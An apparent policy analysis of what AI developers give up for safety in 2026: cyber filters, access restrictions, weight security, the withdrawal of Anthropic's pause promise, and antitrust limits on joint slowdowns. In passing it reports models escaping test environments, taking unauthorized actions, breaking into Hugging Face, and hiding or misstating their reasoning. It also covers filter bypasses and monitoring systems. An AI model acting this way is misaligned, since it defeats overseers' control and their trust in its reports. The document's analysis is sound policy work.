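Anthropic also began keeping business customers' Fable conversations for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) admitted that this "carries real costs for us with customers". Anthropic then worked with more than 100 customers to develop a system that keeps the data on the customer's own cloud servers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention until the system is ready, which means Anthropic dropped the old safeguard for them before the new one was available.

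The filters also lower Fable's test scores, because weaker models handle part of the work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. For the next version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a gap of 0.7 percentage points on a test of scientific work. The two tests are different, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that the filters now lower scores less.

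### DNA companies that screen orders together

A person who gets help from an AI model still needs biological materials to make a weapon. Companies that make DNA to order have faced a similar problem for much longer, since a customer could ask for genes from a dangerous virus. In 2009 five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 percent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity.

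The companies initially disagreed about how careful to be. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a cheaper system that used software to compare orders with a fixed list, while a rival group wanted human experts to review suspicious matches. The consortium adopted human review. No law required this, though the US government was preparing voluntary guidelines, which it published in 2010.

Refusing a dangerous DNA order costs a company very little revenue, because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to place one. Screening software is cheap, and nonprofits now offer some of it for free. Most of the cost comes from paying experts to review harmless orders that look suspicious. If 1 percent of orders need an $80 review, the average cost is 80 cents per order, which is less than 1 percent of a $100 order but 8 percent of a $10 one. As DNA gets cheaper, a company that doesn't screen gains a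 larger price advantage.

Companies outside the consortium also weaken the system, because a customer refused by one company can try another. Even companies that screen may miss dangerous orders. In a test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. The consortium's large market share is a better measure of how widely companies accepted screening than of how much protection it provides.

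A large buyer can make screening more profitable. In 2024 the White House introduced a policy that federally funded researchers should buy DNA only from companies that screen their orders. A company that didn't screen would have lost those customers. But in May 2025 the next administration ordered officials to revise or replace the policy.

AI developers have a similar problem with companies outside the group. If three leading developers block a request but a fourth releases a capable model that anyone can download, the filters at the first three give much less protection. The fourth may also win some customers frustrated by the others' filters.

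### Selling hacking tools to approved customers

Security teams need many of the same abilities as criminals. To protect a company's software, an engineer may have to find a flaw and prove that an attacker could use it. An AI developer that blocked all such work would lose some of its most valuable customers.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its first model of this kind, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected security teams and companies that run critical software, through a program called Project Glasswing. At the time, Anthropic considered no existing safeguards strong enough for a wider release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It released Fable less than three months later.

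Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales, but it could charge approved customers a high price for Mythos Preview, which cost more than twice as much per word as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 later did. The delay also gave Anthropic time to build filters. In the month before Fable's launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the filters.

Outside testers in a reward program spent more than 1,000 hours trying to get around Fable's cyber filters and found no general way to do it, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. The filters also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Fable 5.1 now lets ordinary users look for security flaws but not write programs that exploit them. Anthropic expected users of its coding product to see about 60 percent fewer interruptions as a result. Customers who need the blocked abilities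 can apply for Mythos.

OpenAI has also turned restricted access into a product. In April 2026 it began to rely less on limiting what its models could do and more on verifying who used them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests from approved security workers. In June it let approved security companies use GPT-5.5 in the products they sell, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported.

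Restricted access brings in revenue (V in the adoption condition) that a simple ban would not, so it is easier for a developer to keep the restriction. But the developer earns more when it approves more customers, which gives it a reason to check them less strictly, much as a shipping inspector has a reason to go easy on a shipowner.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot needed another method because it releases its models' weights. People can download the weights and run the models on their own computers, where Moonshot can't check who they are or filter their requests. It also can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

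Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
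| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a Chinese rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have solved 57.2 percentage points more of the tasks than Kimi K3. The cuts removed 9.5 points of that increase, or about a sixth. The released model is therefore still much better at hacking than its predecessor, and anyone who wants a stronger open model for hacking can use DeepSeek's.

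Moonshot doesn't seem to have given up much business by removing K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. It reported that the model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. A company choosing a model to write its software would hardly notice the missing ability. If removing it had also lowered the model's score on ordinary coding by ten points, the decision would be much stronger evidence that Moonshot was willing to lose business for the sake of safety.

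Moonshot also had reasons to improve its reputation. British and American government testers had found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block offensive hacking work, according to The Decoder. K3 had also escaped from a test environment in August, and the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. No known law required the cuts, but they let Moonshot show its critics that it had acted, while giving up little.

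### The export order against Anthropic

American developers came under much more direct pressure. In May 2026 President Trump canceled the signing of an executive order about three hours before the ceremony, partly because he thought the order could slow American companies down. It would have created a voluntary review of frontier models before release. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) thought the order was about as mild as a serious government response could be, but acknowledged that developers that took part would release their models later than those that didn't (D in the adoption condition).

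Trump signed a version of the order on June 2. In it, he asked agencies to design a voluntary framework that would give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, and he expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, and three days after Fable's launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

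The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that the method gave access only to routine defensive work. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the government's letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders had little basis for concluding that the order was justified.

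Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the method in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing and a large amount of computing power. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

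OpenAI was planning to release GPT-5.6 at about the same time. At the government's request, it limited the initial release on June 26 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). But OpenAI said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. The government approved a broad launch by July 8.

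The table separates what the companies chose from what the government required or requested.

| Date in 2026 | Restraint | Source of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected organizations | Anthropic |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 with broad filters | Anthropic |
| June 12 | Anthropic shuts off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Government order |
| June | Anthropic adds a stricter cyber filter | Anthropic, while the order was in force |
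| June 26 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | Government request |
| October | Moonshot removes hacking material from training | Moonshot, under political pressure |

Even the first two decisions were made under some legal pressure. California's SB 53 had required large developers since January to publish and follow a safety policy, and European rules required them to reduce severe risks. Anthropic's original ASL-3 filters, from May 2025, are a clearer case of voluntary restraint because neither law applied yet.

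OpenAI's limits on GPT-5.6 were voluntary only in the narrow sense that no order was in force against it. OpenAI had just seen the administration impose controls on Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that those controls are an implicit threat to every developer. The Center often criticizes the administration, though it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its argument about the threat is persuasive, because a developer that ignores a request to wait two weeks now risks losing its product for longer. Waiting can therefore be more profitable.

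However, the threat doesn't necessarily lead to the right safeguards. The government finalized its framework in August but didn't publish it, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that the public doesn't know which models it covers. A developer that can't tell what will trigger an order has a reason to block too much and to stay on good terms with officials, whether or not doing so makes its models safer.

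### Protecting weights from thieves, rivals and governments

Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its filters or anyone's approval. The other part of ASL-3 is security for the weights.

Model weights are easier to defend because the files are very large. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. If a company limited the flow of data out of its servers to one megabyte per second, copying them would take 16 days, compared with 23 minutes at one gigabyte per second, and security staff would have time to notice. Anthropic included such limits in its ASL-3 protections.

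In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organization RAND describes five security levels, according to the attackers that each should be able to stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- Level 3: organized criminal groups and employees who misuse their access.
- Level 4: ordinary operations by the most capable governments.
- Level 5: those governments' highest-priority operations.

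Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is mainly meant to stop attackers who don't work for governments. In May 2025, about a week before activating it, Anthropic amended its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a government from the attackers ASL-3 must stop. Previously, the only insiders excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a government. ASL-3 therefore seems to fall short of RAND's third security level, at least against employees who know how to get around security.

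The adoption condition explains why a company might stop there. The invented figures below show how the decision changes with the attacker.

| | Stopping criminals | Stopping the strongest governments |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost, including slower research | $100 million | $2 billion |
| Fall in the yearly chance of theft | 6 percentage points | 15 percentage points |
| Company's loss from a theft | $2 billion | $2 billion |
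| Company's expected saving | $120 million | $300 million |
| Society's loss from a theft | $3 billion | $50 billion |
| Society's expected saving | $180 million | $7.5 billion |

The company pays to stop the criminals because it saves $20 million more than it spends. It doesn't pay for protection against the strongest governments, although that would save society almost four times the cost. Most of the harm from theft by a government falls on people outside the company, for example if the government uses the model for cyberattacks.

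High security also slows the company's own work. Researchers want quick access to the weights for their experiments, and every extra approval takes time. A developer that isolated its most important computers from the internet could fall months behind a rival that didn't.

Companies have a much stronger reason to stop competitors from copying their models. Even without stealing a model's weights, a rival can copy many of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on large numbers of its answers. Anthropic has publicly described about 24,000 fraudulent accounts used for distillation. According to Forkast, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Fable on a large scale.

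Anthropic has accepted some inconvenience to customers to prevent distillation. Fable sends suspicious requests to a weaker model, and Fable 5.1 introduced a technical restriction that will eventually affect the software of a small number of customers. Anthropic justifies these measures partly on safety grounds, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But the measures also protect the company's sales, so it would have good reason to adopt them even if the copies were harmless.

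Distillation may also give a developer less reason to spend more on securing its weights. If a foreign competitor can already copy much of what a model does, the developer loses fewer additional sales when that competitor's government steals the weights. Theft could still put the public in much greater danger, because the government would have the whole model with no filters.

RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach its fifth security level, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. A common security standard would keep careful developers from falling behind, but each would still pay for protection that mostly benefits other people. The government therefore has a good reason to share the cost.

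## Promises to pause, 2023 to 2026

Filters and locked servers cost a leading developer money and annoy some customers, but the developer can keep selling models. Keeping a promise to pause can hurt its business far more. Rivals keep working while the developer waits, so it may lose its lead and many of its customers (D in the adoption condition). Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026.

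### What companies promised governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. The White House (2023) announced a second group of eight companies that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased weights, and report what their models could and couldn't do. They didn't set a level of danger at which they would have to stop, and the government created no system for checking whether they kept their promises.

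Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous abilities it tests for and which safeguards it will apply. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below certain limits. But each company set its own limits, and no government could punish a company for ignoring them.

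Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. By March 2026 twelve companies had one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI.

### Whether companies kept the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no tests. They looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average company passed 53 percent of the tests. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, and Apple came last with 13 percent.

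| Promise | What the companies could show |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk named in the promise |
| Share safety information | Average score of 53%. All 16 had joined a forum for sharing, but only two shared non-public information with the government |
| Protect model weights | Average score of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero |
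| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Average score of 34%. Eight companies scored zero |
| Help people identify AI-made audio and images | Average score of 92%, or 84% among the eight companies that make such models |
| Report abilities, limits and tests | All 16 reported their models' abilities |
| Research risks to society | Only Google and Inflection showed that their safety teams had real authority |
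| Help solve society's biggest problems | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |

These scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. A company with excellent security for its model weights scored zero if it didn't disclose it, and it might have had good reason not to, since the details can help someone steal the weights. Only one of the eight promises was a promise to publish anything. Some of the zeros also went to companies that hardly develop models. The scorers themselves found the promises vague, and two people judging the same evidence initially agreed only 76 percent of the time.

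The pattern still fits self-interest. Every company told the public what its models can do, which is also advertising. Wang and colleagues found far less evidence that companies kept promises that bring in no customers, such as guarding against dishonest employees. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum ranked highest, but they also tend to have the most advanced models, and so have more to report.

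### Anthropic's promise and its escape clause

The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, listed levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. Suppose tests in March suggested that a model in training would soon be able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the necessary filters wouldn't be ready until June. Anthropic would have had to stop work on the model for three months, whatever its competitors were doing.

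Anthropic put an exception to its promise in a footnote. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. Anthropic made the exception much broader in October 2024. The company could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case it would also press the US government to act. Williams and Freund write that many people nevertheless thought the promise was binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

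Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy too. According to the list of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, and dropped a fixed safety margin between a model's tested abilities and the danger threshold. In March 2025 it gave up a promise to have tests for the next level ready by the time it built models at the current one. Each change gave Anthropic more room to continue, though some had sensible reasons. The three-month interval, for example, had left staff too busy running tests to improve them.

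The promise was useful while it lasted. Anthropic says it pushed the company to develop the filters against biological weapons that it introduced in May 2025. A team will get help from the rest of the company if missing its deadline could delay a major release. The filters were affordable and ready on time, so Anthropic never had to choose between breaking its promise and accepting a long delay.

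### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic removed the pause commitment on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. One of the three reasons it gave was that its tests couldn't show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

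Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might not be able to provide the safeguards required at higher levels on its own. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argued that if a careful developer paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

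Since then Anthropic has kept two lists, one of what it will do whatever other companies do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarizes the lists in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026.

| If a model can... | Anthropic alone will... | Every developer should... |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current filters and security, or better | Show that individuals and small teams can't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe |
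| Replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | Show the same for well-funded teams, probably with security against most government hackers |
| Sabotage important work that people trust it to do | Report on the model's abilities, its behavior and how staff monitor it | Show that the model won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
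| Automate AI research or greatly speed it up | Start ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test its models' behavior and publish the findings | Show that governments, its own staff (including the chief executive) and the model itself can't cause a catastrophe |

The gap between the two lists is small where protection requires little of the company. Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage, but doesn't guarantee it. For models that automate AI research, it says it can't guarantee any level of safety by acting alone. Its own list for those models includes a lot of useful work, but doesn't require Anthropic to delay a model until the work succeeds.

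Anthropic has also moved the research threshold. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to show that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. Now the threshold is met only if a model can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind the best models by nine, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81. In July Anthropic added that the threshold isn't met if automation only offsets a slowdown from other causes. It will be hard to tell when the threshold has been met. METR, which had extensive access to Anthropic's data in the fall, found that much of the evidence on research speed had several plausible interpretations.

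### Three commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, and to improve its safeguards in a third:

- Anthropic is clearly ahead. If it has a model that crosses the research threshold, or soon will, and no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
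- Competitors are all careful. If every developer with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety, Anthropic will match their protections and delay until it does.
- A competitor has a better safeguard. If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, and it would lose relatively little business by waiting in either. If no rival is close, customers have no comparable model to switch to, and if every rival is careful, they are accepting similar costs. Anthropic makes no promise to delay when several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is probably the most likely situation.

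Even a large lead might not give a developer enough time to make a model safe. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead and needs a year for the safety work. It would wait, perhaps for six months, until its lead was no longer significant, and could then proceed with the model when that work was only half done. It would also have to guess the size of its lead, since developers keep their best models secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

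Since April 2026 the policy has also said that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. This only requires Anthropic to consider a pause, so nobody could show that it had broken the promise.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow for rivals

The other two leading developers also made exceptions for competition. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

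Google DeepMind's 2025 framework was looser. It described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good if only one company adopted them. Whether Google followed the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. Google didn't have to wait for a rival to release anything, and it didn't have to announce that it was using the exception.

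OpenAI's version is the strictest of the three on paper, because a rival must act first and the public must find out. Under Anthropic's October 2024 clause, a rival only had to be approaching a threshold. But OpenAI judges for itself whether the risk has changed, and a company under pressure to release a model will more easily conclude that a competitor has already made the world more dangerous. By early 2026, none of the three companies had an unconditional promise to pause.

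### Honesty about a shared problem, or a promise that gave way

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's change at first but came to view it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three options once safeguards became too expensive. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

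They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10 percent, or about $560 million a month at its third-quarter rate, and the tests are inconclusive. If the safeguards take six months, Anthropic would lose about $3.4 billion by declaring that the model has crossed the threshold, and nothing by deciding that the evidence isn't strong enough. The scientists who interpret the tests would know this. Lawyers respond to a similar incentive when they keep a hacked company's weaknesses out of written reports.

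This is a good argument against letting a company decide when its own promise applies, but a weaker one for dropping the promise, because Anthropic could have given the decision to outsiders. Anthropic did add some outside scrutiny. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models as well as public ones. It must get an outside review if a report both covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out important information. Williams and Freund consider the reports a real improvement, but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly grades its own progress.

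On the less charitable reading, the promise was valuable only because it would bind Anthropic when keeping it was expensive, and Anthropic abandoned it as that time approached. Pausing would also have been a credible warning, because a company doesn't give up billions of dollars to support a claim it doesn't believe. A report that admits to a high risk but defends releasing the model anyway would attract much less attention.

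The two readings overlap more than they seem to, because even a sincere promise can give way to competition. But the shared problem doesn't explain everything Anthropic left out. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of its most capable models. Neither commitment would have put Anthropic far behind a rival, so the fact that it made neither suggests it also wanted to keep its freedom of action for its own sake.

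When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it kept its existing safeguards at full strength. The filters and security it had built were by then easy to maintain, while the promises it withdrew were about future safeguards that could be very burdensome.

### How laws turned frameworks into duties

While Anthropic was loosening its framework, governments were making such frameworks compulsory. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect at the start of 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Anthropic says the principles behind the companies' voluntary policies helped shape such laws.

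These laws make it harder to abandon a framework quietly, but each developer still decides most of what its framework contains. The state can punish a developer for not pausing if its framework says it will pause when a model crosses a certain line, but a developer that promises only to publish a report has to do only that. The laws therefore give developers a reason to promise less. It is unclear whether this influenced Anthropic, which removed its pause commitment eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal obligations, so breaking a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't necessarily have broken the law.

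The penalties are also small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. A fine that size won't persuade any developer to hold back a major model, though the publicity from a fine might.

The European Union comes closest to requiring a pause. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Developers that sign the code agree to set an acceptable level of risk in advance, and not to go ahead with a model that exceeds it until they have reduced the risk. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties apply either way. The maximum fine is generally 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $67 billion a year, Anthropic's rate in the third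 quarter, that is about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

The developer still proposes the acceptable level of risk, and European officials would have to understand its models well enough to challenge that proposal. They can also keep a model out of Europe more easily than they can stop an American company from training it.

### Whether antitrust law blocks a joint slowdown

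Developers that would fall too far behind by pausing alone could all agree to pause together, but American antitrust law makes that risky. An agreement among competitors to produce less is normally illegal, because it usually serves to raise prices. Good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its engineers had to avoid competing on price to keep buildings safe.

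*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* lists an agreed pause as one form of cooperation that could reduce the danger, and restrictions on output as one of the antitrust concerns. It argues that the possibility of a lawsuit can discourage companies from cooperating even if they would win. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. That same year, the federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, in force since 2000, so companies now have less guidance.

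The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do:

| Action | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One developer delays its own model | Very low |
| Developers share jailbreaks or agree on a safety test | Fairly low, if they don't also share prices or product plans |
| Developers agree not to release stronger models for six months | High |
| Congress orders all of them to wait | None for obeying the law |

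Antitrust law therefore probably blocks a private agreement to pause for a fixed time, the kind that would best protect each developer from losing business to the others. A developer can still pause alone, ask Congress for an exemption, or ask the Justice Department for its view of a proposed agreement before signing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to accept this distinction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support.

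An exemption wouldn't help developers check whether their rivals had stopped. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would require several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had done so. Training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", the company said, according to Quartz. A developer that secretly continued could take the lead. An American exemption also wouldn't bind a Chinese developer.

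### What developers delayed in 2026

Security incidents in the summer of 2026 led to the clearest voluntary delays so far. Anthropic's models had taken unauthorized actions during tests, and OpenAI's had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Its product teams also stopped developing new features. In April, it had begun moving product engineers, about 150 in all, to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security goals before returning to its old work. Both companies also slowed some releases or gave selected partners access first, but neither stopped developing stronger models.

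OpenAI introduced a tool that alerts its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model, and automatically pauses the activity if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic built a similar system and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. These pauses stop a particular task, not the development of a model, so firms give up far less than they would under the kind of pause promised in 2023.

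Reassigning engineers is also cheap for a company of Anthropic's size. If each of the 150 engineers costs $1 million a year, the annual total is $150 million, less than one day's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The delayed features and training probably cost more, but Anthropic hasn't said how long the training pause lasted or what it gave up. It has since released two newer versions of Fable.

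In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He had come to believe that AI was speeding up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers could now learn much by studying existing models. But he committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, which was to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. He left limits on the pace of progress to industry agreements and governments.

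Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made the proposal. This is a fair reason for suspicion, because a joint slowdown would let the leader keep its lead while spending less to defend it. But Anthropic's position doesn't show that the proposal is wrong, since the leader would also have the most to lose by slowing down alone.

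In November Amodei went further and outlined a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), though he said Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He also asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, which he says makes those companies more interested in it. Recruiting therefore gives a restraint some value to the firm (V in the adoption condition) even if customers don't care about it. This incentive probably works best for practices that rivals can copy without losing months.

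### Staff doubts about the strongest models

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills, an Axios reporter, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the models were hard or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared executives would put profit first. Interviews with so few anonymous sources can't show how common these views are, but the sources had seen more than outsiders can.

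OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither company committed to a particular delay in its reply.

Some people at the companies want to keep the strongest models for internal use. A developer would give up much less this way than in a pause, because it could still use a model to write code, do research and build its successor. It would lose sales but might gain on its rivals. Keeping a model internal would protect the public from misuse by customers, but not from a model that escapes during a test, as OpenAI's did before attacking Hugging Face. Anthropic said in its reply that a model isn't safe just because it is internal.

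Two days before Mills's article, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a way to slow down without a single fixed pause. Developers would adopt common limits on how capable their models could become, and wouldn't cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One measure of capability would be pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model. Because each company would adopt the limits individually, the plan might avoid some of the antitrust risk of a formal agreement.

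Anthropic's chief science officer responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems through trial and error. A developer could therefore stay within a loss limit and still make its models much better at hacking. The companies would also have to measure loss on the same text, since some texts are easier to predict than others.

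Limits based on computing power have a similar weakness. SB 53, for example, classifies a model as a frontier model once its training takes more than 10^26 operations, but better methods can make a model more dangerous without exceeding that threshold.

Neither company has announced a limit it will refuse to cross. If one did, a shared measure would let outsiders see whether it had kept that promise, which was hard to judge under Anthropic's original policy.

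### Whether Anthropic's owners would let it wait

Investors could make a pause harder by replacing managers who gave up revenue. Anthropic's share structure largely prevents this. When the company filed to go public in October 2026, Fortune reported that ordinary shareholders would have almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. A single share, held through a company that belongs to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, and they can do so without losing that vote.

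Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. Together, these arrangements prevent shareholders from easily voting out the leadership for pausing, but they don't reduce the losses a pause could cause. Shareholders could still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and make its stock less attractive to employees as pay. Customers could also leave, and Anthropic would still have to pay for much of the computing it has already ordered.

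The trust has some power over safety decisions as well. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally decide whether to go ahead with a model. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the danger, both the board and the trust must approve. The trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report. The policy doesn't let the trust order a pause, though the directors it elects could replace a chief executive who refused one.

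These powers aren't permanent. The founders lose their controlling vote if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, and Anthropic can amend the trust's powers. For now, a small group could hold back a model at great expense without investors' approval. Amodei, who is part of that group, opposes a pause.
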